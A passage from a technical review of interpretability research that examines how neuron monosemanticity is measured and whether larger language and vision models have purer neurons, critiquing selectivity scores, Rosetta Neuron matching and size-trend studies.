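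Zhang and Wang then applied the ranking test to more than 600 sparse autoencoders. The quarter of features that accounted for the largest share of activation averaged 61.8% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the rest. They interpret this as hidden polysemanticity in the features that matter most. The difference is small, and 35% of the autoencoders did not show it. A broad feature may also be harder to describe in a sentence even if it isn't a mixture.

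However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern without a language model, in 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts. The dominant features were less likely than the others to fire within a single concept. This makes it more plausible that mixing at least partly explains the small deficit in real models. The result concerns dictionary features, not individual neurons, but it is a reason to check whether a neuron's importance to the model affects how reliably a judge can assess it.

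### Graded scores based on image similarity

A yes-or-no verdict treats a neuron with one odd image in its grid the same as a neuron with twenty unrelated images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a graded alternative called the MonoSemanticity score. They run a large set of images through a separate vision model, which turns each image into a vector, and use the cosine between two vectors as a measure of how similar the images are. They also rescale the neuron's activations so that the weakest is 0 and the strongest is 1. The score is then an average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images in a pair activate the neuron:

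MonoSemanticity score = sum of (a_i · a_j · similarity_ij) / sum of (a_i · a_j), over all pairs of different images i and j

Here a_i is the rescaled activation on image i. Every image counts in proportion to its activation, so the score has no cutoff at the 20th image.

The table compares this score with the top-20 grid for five idealised neurons on 50,000 images. The neurons have no noise and respond only to images of their own features. Two images have an assumed similarity of 0.8 if they show the same feature and 0 if they show different ones.

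| Features the neuron responds to | Isolation of the main feature | Main-feature images in the top 20 | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in 500 images | Infinite | 20 | 0.80 |
| One, in 10 images | Infinite | 10 | 0.80 |
| Two of equal strength, in 6,000 and 50 images | About 106 | Usually 20 | 0.79 |
| Two, in 500 images each, the second 70% as strong | About 2 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Two of equal strength, in 500 images each | 1 | About 10 | 0.40 |

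The MonoSemanticity score ranks these neurons in the same order as the isolation score. The grid doesn't show this order, since it looks the same for the first and fourth neurons and makes the second look mixed although it is pure.

The score also agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the strongest images for two neurons and asked which set was more monosemantic. They used 1,000 such questions and 71 participants, with three people answering each question. The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time (79.0% in an earlier preprint). Agreement was only 56.6%, little better than chance, when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, but it was 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

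The overall figure assumes that differences of every size up to 0.9 are equally common. The average scores of two similarly sized models might differ by much less than 0.1. A comparison of hundreds of neurons could still detect such a difference if the errors in the score don't favour one of the models. The participants also saw only the strongest images, so their answers don't test how well the score detects features further down the ranking.

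The table's scores depend on the assumption that neurons have no response to other images. If the first neuron's rescaled activation on all the other images averaged 0.03, its score would fall from 0.80 to about 0.05, because there are so many other images. Pach and colleagues found that the best original unit in every CLIP layer they tested scored only 0.01, while the best unit from a sparse autoencoder of the same width scored at least 0.57. The original units are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, or of the model's final output. They are not MLP neurons, and no nonlinearity keeps most of their activations near zero.

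Suppose such a unit has Gaussian activations over 50,000 images. After rescaling, the average image has an activation of about 0.5. The 20 strongest images carry less than a millionth of the total weight, so the score would be almost the same whether they showed 20 koalas or 20 unrelated objects. The low scores may therefore reflect how often these units are active as much as how many features they mix, and they don't show that the strongest images have nothing in common.

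Rare firing can instead inflate a unit's score. A unit that fires on only two nearly identical images will score close to 1, even if it would respond to many other features in a larger collection. Pach and colleagues found that autoencoders with fewer active units per image had higher scores overall. Better separation of features could explain this, but so could rarer firing. Activation kurtosis has the same ambiguity.

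Their results also show why the best score is a poor basis for comparing autoencoders of different sizes. The highest score generally rose with the number of units and reached 1.00 in the largest autoencoder. That autoencoder has 64 times as many units as the original layer, which gives it many more chances to contain an exceptional one. Scores across all units improved only until the autoencoder was four times as wide as the layer, and then declined.

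Similarity scores also depend on which images the separate vision model represents as similar. Pach and colleagues compare whole images, so a neuron for stripes could score badly because zebras, awnings and shirts look different overall. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by cropping each strong example to the part that activates the neuron. A general-purpose model such as CLIP then turns each crop into a vector, and averaging these vectors gives each neuron a position in a space that people can search with words or pictures.

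An average position can't distinguish a neuron that responds to two unrelated things from one that responds to something in between. A neuron for parrots and bicycles would have an average position between the two, and so might a neuron for brightly coloured toys. Dreyer and colleagues therefore include separate measures of clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy. Their method still starts from the strongest examples, so it misses any weaker second feature that doesn't appear in them.

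## Comparing groups of neurons that change with model size

The third premise is that the groups of neurons compared across model sizes differ only in isolation. If each group contained a different kind of neuron, the trend in average scores would be misleading even if the score measured isolation perfectly. The premise is hard to guarantee because a neuron is labeled "Rosetta" only if it matches a neuron in another model. The matching procedure picks a new group at every size, and a neuron that gets the label in one model might not have gotten it in a larger model with more candidates for a match.

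### A smaller share at each size

The share of neurons that are Rosetta neurons shrinks by a factor of roughly 3 to 7 from the smallest language models to the largest. The vision models cover a narrower range of sizes, from 40 thousand to 600 thousand neurons, so their share shrinks by a factor of about 2 to 4.

A smaller share can mean a more select group. Suppose that every neuron has a match quality and a selectivity, that both are normally distributed, and that they correlate at 0.5. If the best-matching 20% of neurons count as Rosetta Neurons, their mean selectivity is 0.70 standard deviations above the average for all neurons. If only the best-matching 5% count, it is 1.03. The group looks more selective, although neither distribution has changed and no neuron has become purer. (This is a calculation for an idealised population. Dravid and colleagues do not discuss how a shrinking share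 would affect their selectivity scores.)

A pass rate changes in the same way. If a judge passes the most selective 30% of all neurons, the pass rate among Rosetta Neurons rises from about 58% to 72% as their share of all neurons falls from 20% to 5%.

Kurtosis has a long upper tail, which can make the selection effect larger. If the logarithm of the score were normal with a standard deviation of 2, the Rosetta mean would rise from about 21 to 38. But if scores are never negative and the stricter group is a subset of the looser one, the mean cannot rise by more than the factor by which the group's share of neurons shrinks. Selection alone could therefore explain a doubling of mean vocabulary kurtosis, but not a tenfold rise.

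### What should happen to the other neurons

Selection should also raise the mean selectivity of the neurons without a match. The neurons that lose the Rosetta label are less selective than the average Rosetta Neuron but more selective than the average non-Rosetta neuron, so moving them to the non-Rosetta group raises both means. In the normal example, the non-Rosetta mean rises from −0.17 to −0.05.

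Dravid and colleagues report that the share of Rosetta neurons falls with model size in Pythia and in the vision models, so selection alone does not account for their results. A stronger correlation between match quality and selectivity in larger models would not easily account for them either. If the share fell from 20% to 5%, the correlation would have to more than triple to lower the mean selectivity of non-Rosetta neurons, which is impossible if it starts at 0.5.

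Besides the effect of selection, larger models might contain a higher proportion of unselective neurons that never match anything. The table combines the two changes, assuming the extra neurons have a mean selectivity of −0.5. In each of the larger models, 5% of neurons are Rosetta Neurons.

| Model | Rosetta mean | Non-Rosetta mean |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, 20% Rosetta | 0.70 | −0.17 |
| Larger model, stricter matching only | 1.03 | −0.05 |
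| Larger model, three-quarters extra neurons, equally strict matching | 0.70 | −0.43 |
| Larger model, half extra neurons, somewhat stricter matching | 0.88 | −0.31 |

In the last row, the Rosetta mean rises and the background mean falls, which is the reported pattern. The polarization claim would be right that the background is less selective on average, but wrong about the Rosetta neurons, because their mean rises only through stricter selection.

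It is unclear whether matching becomes stricter as models grow. Mutual nearest neighbours must each be the other's most correlated neuron, and larger models have more candidates. However, the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons still match if neither has a better partner. Dravid and colleagues varied the strictness of the rule to check the number of matches, but did not report how the selectivity scores changed.

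### Shared causes of matching and kurtosis

The selection effect occurs only if match quality correlates with the selectivity score. Isolation could produce that correlation, but so could the shape of a neuron's activation distribution, because Pearson correlation and kurtosis both give extra weight to large activations.

Pearson correlation averages the product of two neurons' standardized activations, so an input on which both are 30 standard deviations above their means counts 900 times as much as one on which both are one standard deviation above. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 10 on the same 0.1% of tokens. On the other 99.9%, their activations are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two neurons still correlate at 0.91, and each has an activation kurtosis of about 820.

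By the variance definition, each neuron isolates whatever occurs at those tokens, with a score of about 10. If the event were ten times rarer and the response about three times as strong, the correlation and the isolation score would stay the same, but the kurtosis would rise about tenfold. If the event were ten times rarer but the response stayed at 10, the correlation would drop to 0.50. Matching therefore favours neurons with extreme responses to rare features, rather than rare features in general, and those neurons have very high kurtosis. A Rosetta group that includes more of them will have a higher mean activation kurtosis even if its members are no purer.

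A quirk of the model can have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found 105 neurons in GPT2 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and they excluded such markers when computing correlations. Dravid and colleagues remove comparable tokens from vision models but don't describe doing so for text. If two otherwise unrelated neurons both jumped to 50 times their usual standard deviation at the first position of every 1,000-token passage, their activations would correlate at 0.71, and each neuron would have an activation kurtosis of about 500.

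A change can raise a neuron's kurtosis without helping it match another neuron. For example, if two neurons have Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.5, passing both through a ReLU raises their excess kurtosis from 0 to 2.4 but lowers their correlation to 0.43.

The link to vocabulary kurtosis is less direct, because that score comes from output weights, but predictable text could explain it. A neuron that responds to the opening words of a standard software licence will fire rarely and perhaps very strongly, and it will probably promote only a few tokens, since the next word is nearly certain. It could match well and score highly even if it also responded weakly to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found that GPT2's recurring neurons tend to have very high activation kurtosis, and that almost all of those in later layers raise or lower the probability of a particular set of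 tokens.

In vision, the match and the judge's verdict can depend on the same few images. For example, the neuron that responds strongly to parrots and less strongly to bicycles might be compared with a neuron in the partner model that responds strongly to parrots and less strongly to umbrellas. The two would correlate at about 0.67, which might well be enough for a match, and the judge would see only parrots.

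The shuffled-input test does not rule out these shared causes. It shows that large activations produce few matches unless they occur on the same inputs in both models. But it does not show whether neurons with extreme responses match more easily than others when both kinds share a feature.

Matches for the rarest features also depend on very little data, since a feature found at one token in a million appears only about ten times in the 10 million tokens used for matching. Dravid and colleagues found that the matched set became steadily more stable as they increased the amount of text from a thousand tokens to 100 million. They tested one pair of models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, so their results don't show whether 10 million tokens serve small and large models equally well.

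### Layers, families and partners

The layers that Rosetta Neurons come from vary between models. They are concentrated in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B and the second-smallest OpenCLIP model, but not of every model. Dravid and colleagues reasonably use their depth analysis to check that the matches do not all come from one region, but this check does not make the groups comparable.

A group's mean vocabulary kurtosis can change when the share of its neurons from each layer changes, because different kinds of neuron occur in different layers. In GPT2, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for single words appear mostly in the first two layers and neurons for the previous token mostly in layers 4 to 6. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after the halfway point, but neurons that suppress them are more common near the end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern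 in their output weights. In vision, a group with more early neurons might contain more that respond to colours and textures, which the judge is explicitly prompted to accept.

The Pythia curve is the best controlled in other respects, because every model in it was trained on the same data and is paired with an OPT model. But the OPT partner grows along with the Pythia model, which could change which Pythia neurons count as Rosetta Neurons. If Pythia-410M has an excellent JavaScript neuron and OPT-350M has none, the Pythia neuron has no true counterpart, however pure it is. If a larger OPT model does have a JavaScript neuron, the equivalent neuron in a larger Pythia model can count as a Rosetta Neuron without being any purer.

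This could explain part of the shift towards code and mathematics among Rosetta Neurons. Random samples of other neurons show no matching decline, but that group is so large that it could lose many code neurons without a visible change. Dravid and colleagues always enlarge both models together, so readers cannot tell from their curves how much of a change comes from growth in Pythia and how much from growth in its partner.

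The partner model's training data matters for the same reason. Dravid and colleagues note that GPT2-1.5B was trained on little code, so a Pythia neuron for a particular programming language is less likely to have a counterpart there than in a model trained on a lot of code.

More factors change from point to point on the OpenCLIP curve. Switching between families of image generators changes which neurons are available to match and which images the judge sees. The largest "OpenCLIP" model is also from a separate line of models, EVA-02, while the other four are standard vision transformers. A rise in the score at the last point could be due to size, the EVA-02 design or the new image generator. The DINOv2 curve avoids these changes of family, but it has only three points.

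### Universal neurons in GPT2

An earlier study by Gurnee and colleagues compared models that were much more alike. They used five versions of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium, which differed within each size only in the random seed used in training, and later repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M. Neurons are most likely to recur in models with the same architecture and data, so the share that recurred would be a rough upper limit for less similar models.

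For each neuron in one version, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. To estimate how high that correlation would be if individual neurons had no special status, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons, which approximately rotates the layer's axes. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with real neurons minus its best correlation with the mixtures, averaged over the four models. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, though they acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

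| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |

(The figures for GPT2-medium do not quite agree, since 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%.)

The share of neurons that are universal falls from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium, as it does in the Rosetta results, but here the number of universal neurons falls too. With an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7, the number would have risen by 60% to 100%. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the effect of size an open question.

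Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large. The two models differ in training data, in how they encode position and in whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. One or more of these differences, or another difference between the model families, can evidently change the share as much as moving from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium does.

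Duplicate neurons may be part of the reason. GPT2-small has more neurons with nearly identical weights than the other two models do, and the threshold counts every near-duplicate as universal. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching can leave some of these near-duplicates in the non-Rosetta group, where they would raise the mean if they were highly selective.

The choice of partner model mattered little when only the seed changed. A neuron's best correlation differed between the most and least similar partners by an average of 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 across universal neurons. The choice may matter more when comparing different families of image generators, which differ much more than models that differ only in seed.

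The random mixtures are a good test of whether neurons matter as units, but they are less useful for testing whether extreme activations help neurons match. Each mixture combines thousands of neurons, so its activity will usually be closer to Gaussian than a single neuron's. The baseline therefore removes the heavy tails as well as the individual neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues report most statistics as percentiles among neurons in the same layer so that they can compare layers and models. A percentile doesn't change if every score in a layer triples, so neither the multiplying effect of model width nor a shift towards layers with higher scores can produce a trend in percentiles. Either could produce a trend in the raw means that Dravid and colleagues plot for models of different sizes.

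Percentiles can miss a real improvement, because if every neuron in a layer became purer by the same factor, no percentile would change. They also don't remove the selection effect. In the normal example, the mean percentile of Rosetta Neurons would rise from about 70 to 78 as their share fell from 20% to 5%.

### Recurrence as evidence of isolation

The changing groups would matter less if a neuron's recurrence across networks were good evidence that it represents a single feature, because membership in a group would then mean roughly the same thing at every model size. The theoretical argument for treating recurrence as such evidence is that there are a few ways to represent a feature cleanly but a great many ways to mix it with others, so two networks that mix features independently are unlikely to arrive at the same mixture.

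Dravid and colleagues model this by assuming that each neuron's interference is a random combination of L available features. The correlation between the interference in two networks is then zero on average and typically about 1/√L in size. It would be about 0.32 with only ten features, but about 0.03 with 1,000, which is too little to make two mixed neurons match well.

The argument therefore depends on how much the mixtures of features in neurons can vary between networks, and they may not vary much between networks trained on similar text. Two features that never occur together can share a neuron with little interference. The same pairs meet this condition in both networks, so both might combine the same features.

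Encouragingly, Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT2 usually have a clear interpretation. For example, 18 of the 26 letters each have a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and next most to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to plurals, negation or places in Canada.

To find such neurons, they ran several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variance a simple label explains. This is close to measuring isolation directly. If a label explains 80% of the variance, the neuron's isolation score for that label is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. But they used the tests to sort universal neurons into families and do not report how many other neurons would have passed. Neurons in different models might also match on common features while differing on rare ones, as near-duplicates inside GPT2 may do. Recurrence would then be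 evidence that two neurons share a main feature, but not that they respond to nothing else.

### Stability in learned dictionaries

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, found that the more stable a set of features learned by sparse autoencoders was, the more monosemantic its members were, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.71. "Stability" here describes how easily the entries in one autoencoder's dictionary can be told apart, not whether a feature reappears in another model, so the result does not address the link between recurrence and isolation.

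The definition of stability comes from a theorem about sparse combinations. If each input uses at most K dictionary entries, and the overlap between any two entries is below 1/(2K − 1), then no other combination of K or fewer entries gives the same result. With K = 10 the overlap must be below 0.053, and with K = 50 it must be below 0.010. Real dictionaries rarely meet this condition for every input and every pair of entries, so Hu and colleagues define stability as the largest fraction q for which the condition holds when K and the overlap are both set at their q-th quantiles.

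They measured monosemanticity separately. For each autoencoder, they sampled ten entries and, for each entry, up to ten inputs chosen at random from those that activated it. A language model, with human checks, then found the largest subset of those inputs that one concept could explain. For image models, a person did this alone. An entry's score is the fraction of its sampled inputs in that subset. Because the inputs are sampled at random, this test is less likely to miss a weak second feature than a grid of the strongest examples is.

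The two measures use different information, since the judge never sees how much the entries overlap. But both can depend on sparsity. Using fewer entries per input makes the stability condition easier to meet. It also makes each entry activate on fewer inputs, and an entry that activates on very few inputs gets a high score almost automatically. Ten unrelated inputs give a score of 0.1, two give 0.5, and a single input gives 1.

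This could easily have happened. The language dictionaries had about 220,000 entries, and Hu and colleagues trained each on 300,000 inputs. If each input used ten entries, the average entry would activate on only about 14 inputs, and many would activate on fewer than ten. With 50 entries per input, the average would be about 68. Sparser dictionaries may also have purer entries, but the correlation does not distinguish this from the effect of scoring fewer inputs.

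The correlation is also based on only 40 points, each an average for one of five autoencoder designs on one of eight combinations of model and dataset. The designs differ greatly in stability. On Wikipedia text, the two that fix the number of active entries at 50 scored between 39% and 51%, while the design that Hu and colleagues propose scored above 99%. The correlation was positive within each of the eight combinations, from 0.37 to 0.93, but those figures compare the same five designs across layers or stages of image generation.

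The experiment did not test whether an entry would reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed, let alone in another model. Hu and colleagues calculated stability for ordinary MLP neurons in three language models and found it generally low, but none of the 40 points represents neurons.

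## Why studies of model size disagree

Researchers were asking whether larger models have purer neurons well before Dravid and colleagues described the Neuron Polarization Effect. Studies since 2022 have variously found that larger models have more pure neurons, that their neurons are less pure, and that size makes no difference. The studies disagree partly because they use different selectivity scores. In addition, some count the pure neurons, some average over randomly chosen neurons, and some look only at the best neuron for each feature. In the same set of models, one of these quantities can rise with size while another falls.

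### How one change can produce opposite trends

The capacity theory that Dravid and colleagues propose illustrates why studies of model size can disagree. In its worked example, a hundredfold increase in neurons multiplies both the number of Rosetta Neurons and their mean isolation by ten, while their share of all neurons falls to a tenth of what it was. Mean isolation over all neurons stays at 1, because in the theory a network's total isolation is proportional to its number of neurons.

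A researcher who sampled 1,000 neurons at random from each network would probably report that average isolation declines with size. The sample from the smaller network would contain about four Rosetta Neurons, but the sample from the larger one would have a 68% chance of containing none. Because Rosetta Neurons account for nearly all the isolation, the sample average would usually fall even though the true average was constant.

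### Counting pure neurons in toy networks

Jermyn and colleagues could count monosemantic neurons directly because they knew every feature in their toy networks. They kept the number of features at 512 and varied the number of neurons. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, but the monosemantic share peaked at one neuron per feature and was lower in larger networks.

Some decline past that point is unsurprising, since 512 features are too few for each of 1,024 neurons to have its own. Two neurons can respond to the same feature, but only a few did. Jermyn and colleagues also suspect that they stopped training the largest networks too early to see the full share of monosemantic neurons. In those networks, the number of monosemantic neurons was still rising after the loss had levelled off.

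The learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes) also had a large effect. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at several learning rates, but with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. About half the neurons were monosemantic at the highest rate, while many more were polysemantic at low rates. Developers usually train larger language models at lower learning rates, so if real models behaved like these toy ones, monosemanticity could fall with size because of the learning rate alone.

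### The best neuron and the average neuron

Two studies of the Pythia language models show most clearly how the choice of neurons affects the result. Both used the same labelled text, but one found improvement with model size and the other found decline.

Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from neuron activations. They limited each probe to a fixed number of neurons, from 256 down to one. If one neuron predicts a feature almost as well as 256 do, the model represents that feature sparsely. They tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and took the best result from any layer.

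Representations became sparser on average as models grew, but the trend varied by feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people tended to become sparser. Those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and the smallest models seemed to represent some of the simplest properties of text more sparsely than larger models did. Some features gained a dedicated neuron only once the model was large enough. Others split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed erratically.

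Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness. Small models already learn the parts of speech, so extra size changes little there, while less common facts get their own neurons only in larger models. But a broad feature that has one neuron in a small model may be split across several in a larger one.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models over the same range of sizes. They measured how strongly each neuron favoured one label in three of the same datasets, which cover natural languages, programming languages and the sources of the text. By their measure, monosemanticity fell as model size increased on all three datasets.

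For programming languages, the best neurons improved while the average neuron got worse. The best neuron can improve even when the average doesn't, because a larger model has more neurons to pick from. The smallest model has about 12,000 and the largest about 524,000. If each neuron's fit to a feature were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, we would expect the best of 12,000 to be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 524,000 to be 4.7 above it. The larger model would have a better neuron for the feature, but its typical neuron would be no purer.

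### Pure neurons that match no label

The measure that Wang and colleagues used comes from their earlier paper. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, score each activation by how far it lies from the neuron's average:

score of an activation = (activation − mean)² / variance

This score averages 1 over all inputs for every neuron, pure or mixed, so it is informative only when averaged over the inputs with one label. Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate an average for each label and keep the highest. They also compare the scores for that label with the scores for all inputs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

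Neurons that sparse probing had already identified as monosemantic served as a check. They scored much higher on their own label than random neurons did on their best label. The measure can therefore find a neuron that tracks a label, but it can't identify a monosemantic neuron whose feature isn't on the list of labels.

The table shows both statistics for four idealised neurons that are either on or off. The text is divided equally among nine languages, the number in one of the datasets.

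| What turns the neuron on | Average score on its best label | K–S statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All French text | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| All French and all Greek text | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| One topic, found in a tenth of French text and nowhere else | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| Questions, equally common in every language | 1.0 | 0 |

The question neuron responds to one coherent feature, but it has the lowest possible score on both statistics. The K–S statistic is also far higher for the mixture of French and Greek than for the neuron for a single French topic. If larger models have more neurons for narrow topics, or for features that occur across languages, the K–S statistic would fall without any loss of purity.

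Neurons for narrower topics within one language can't explain both declines, because the average score also fell and the table shows that these neurons score high on that measure. A growing proportion of neurons unrelated to the labels could explain both. Suppose that language neurons score 8 and all others score 1. If language neurons made up 5% of the neurons in the smallest model and 1% in the largest, the average would drop from 1.35 to 1.07, even though the largest model would have almost nine times as many language neurons.

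The decline is good evidence that a random neuron in a larger Pythia model reveals less about a text's language or source, but weaker evidence that the neuron mixes more features. Still, the decline is consistent with the fall in vocabulary kurtosis among Pythia's non-Rosetta neurons, which would make up most of a random sample.

### What disabling a French neuron shows

Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They based this partly on an experiment that followed Gurnee and colleagues. They disabled one neuron for French in each of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction error increased less in the larger models.

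This shows that each French neuron matters less in a larger model, not that it is less specific to French. Wang and colleagues describe these neurons as typically monosemantic because disabling one did substantial damage only on French text. If a neuron had come to respond to both French and something else, disabling it should have done damage there too.

A larger model also has more neurons to share the same work. In the measurements by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), the damage fell by a factor of 40 between the smallest and largest of these models, while the number of neurons rose by a factor of about 43. If the number of neurons sharing a fixed amount of work on French grew in proportion to the total, we would expect roughly this result even if every French neuron stayed equally pure. One neuron per model is too little data to test that explanation.

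Wang and colleagues then suppressed high-scoring activations during training and reported better performance. That result is relevant to whether monosemantic neurons help a model, but it doesn't show whether larger models have fewer of them.

### A score that depends on the weights

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) checked this hypothesis in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* and found no consistent trend. They used a statistic that Gurnee and colleagues introduced, the length of a neuron's input weight vector multiplied by the neuron's bias. They interpret a more negative product as a sign of lower monosemanticity.

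In Pythia, the 410-million-parameter model appeared more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model appeared less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The two largest GPT-2 models appeared more monosemantic than GPT2-medium. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from another developer, appeared less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity has no clear relationship with size, and that comparisons between models may be unreliable because training data and methods differ.

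Their caution is sensible, but the statistic is also flawed because it reflects how crowded the features are in the vector that a neuron reads, which need not match how many features activate the neuron. Suppose that four features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and only one occurs at a time. A ReLU neuron can respond to just one of them with input weights of length 1 and no bias. With eight features, the neighbouring directions are closer, so the neuron needs weights of length 3.4 and a bias of −2.4 to avoid responding to them. The product of weight length and bias falls from 0 to about −8, although the neuron responds to exactly one feature in both cases.

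In the toy networks built by Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic neurons had negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones, so the statistic would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Gurnee and colleagues did find the most negative products in early layers, where they also found many polysemantic neurons. The statistic may therefore still be informative about real models, but it can't settle a disagreement about purity.

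Yan and colleagues found that monosemanticity rose, by their measures, when they trained existing models further on human preferences. The models stayed the same size, so this isn't evidence that larger models have purer neurons. For Llama models, which have no biases, they used cosines to measure how much a layer's activations differ between inputs. Rotating the layer's axes would leave all of these cosines unchanged, even if it turned pure neurons into thoroughly mixed ones.

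### How well people and models can predict a neuron

In vision, the largest test of model size with human judges found no improvement in interpretability. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new images would activate it strongly. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

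The study tested 84 random units in each of nine models, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most of the models were convolutional networks, whose units are activation maps across an image rather than MLP neurons. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference to average accuracy, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

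This is strong evidence against a large improvement in the average unit over that range. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of ten percentage points. Given the variation in their pilot study, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 4.5 points. If 5% of units improved from 80% to 100%, the average would rise by one point. The study could therefore easily have missed a small group of units that improved.

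An average can also stay the same because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the two models trained on the larger collection of images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on the smaller collection. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that more data may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

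People's accuracy doesn't directly measure purity either, since a unit that responds equally to parrots and bicycles would be easy to predict if the examples included both. Choosing between extreme images is also easy. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from around the 99th percentile of activation in two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply. They didn't compare all nine models on these harder images.

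They also tested whether units that fire rarely are easier to interpret. They measured how much of a unit's activation map was zero or below, and how often the whole map was zero or below. Neither measure had a meaningful relationship with people's accuracy. This is a reason not to replace human judgement with sparse firing, or with scores that depend heavily on it, such as activation kurtosis. It doesn't show whether these scores or human judgement are closer to measuring isolation.

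In language models, a similar kind of score reportedly gets worse with size. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, then scored the explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Scores fell steeply as the explained model grew, according to Bau Lab's research summary *Automated Interpretability*.

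Part of the fall in scores with model size could come from the explainer. OpenAI reported that average scores rise when a more capable model writes the explanations, so a low score can mean that GPT-4 failed to describe a neuron that has a clear function. If neurons in larger models respond to subtler features, scores would fall even if each neuron responded to only one feature. Changing the activation function of the explained model also changed the scores, which complicates comparisons between models of different designs.

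Here too, the average is a poor guide to the best neurons. In one layer that Bau Lab describes, the average neuron scored 0.147, but about 1.5% of neurons scored above 0.718. The average could fall even if that small group improved. But even a good explanation may not establish purity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fired on all the text that fitted their explanation and on nothing else, and found high error rates even for the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about.

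### Which results are compatible

The table shows what each study compared. Most of the studies predate 2025. Apart from those in the study by Dravid and colleagues, the language models in the table whose sizes are given above have at most 6.9 billion parameters.

| Study | Measure | Neurons compared | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Response to one known feature | Count of pure neurons | Rises |
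| Jermyn and colleagues | Response to one known feature | Share of all neurons | Peaks at one neuron per feature |
| Gurnee and colleagues (2023) | Accuracy of sparse probes | Best neurons for each feature | Rises on average, varies by feature |
| Bills and colleagues | Prediction from an explanation | Mean | Falls, according to Bau Lab |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Prediction by people | Mean of 84 random units | No clear change |
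| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Damage from disabling a neuron | One selected French neuron per model | Falls |
| Yan and colleagues | Input weights and bias | Summary of each layer | Inconsistent |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Deviation on the best label | Mean of 1,000 random neurons | Falls |
| Dravid and colleagues | Matching between models | Count and share of Rosetta Neurons | Count rises, share falls |
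| Dravid and colleagues | Vocabulary kurtosis or AI judge | Means or pass rates of two groups | Rises for Rosetta Neurons, falls for the rest |

Most of these results could be true together. Larger models could have more pure neurons that make up a smaller share of the total. The best of those neurons could become purer while the average across all neurons stays the same or falls. No study in the table that averages over random neurons finds a clear rise, and the main evidence of improvement comes from selected neurons. Polarization would produce this pattern. We would also expect it if larger models simply had more neurons to choose from, so agreement between the studies doesn't confirm that selected neurons improve for the reason Dravid and colleagues propose.

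### Conflicts that remain

The vision results are hard to reconcile. Dravid and colleagues report that the judged monosemanticity rate falls with model size among non-Rosetta neurons, which are the large majority. Randomly chosen units should therefore get worse on average as models grow, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no clear decline. However, the largest model Zimmermann and colleagues tested has 89 million parameters, while the smallest in the Dravid study has about 80 million. The decline could begin only in larger models, or the two tests could measure different things.

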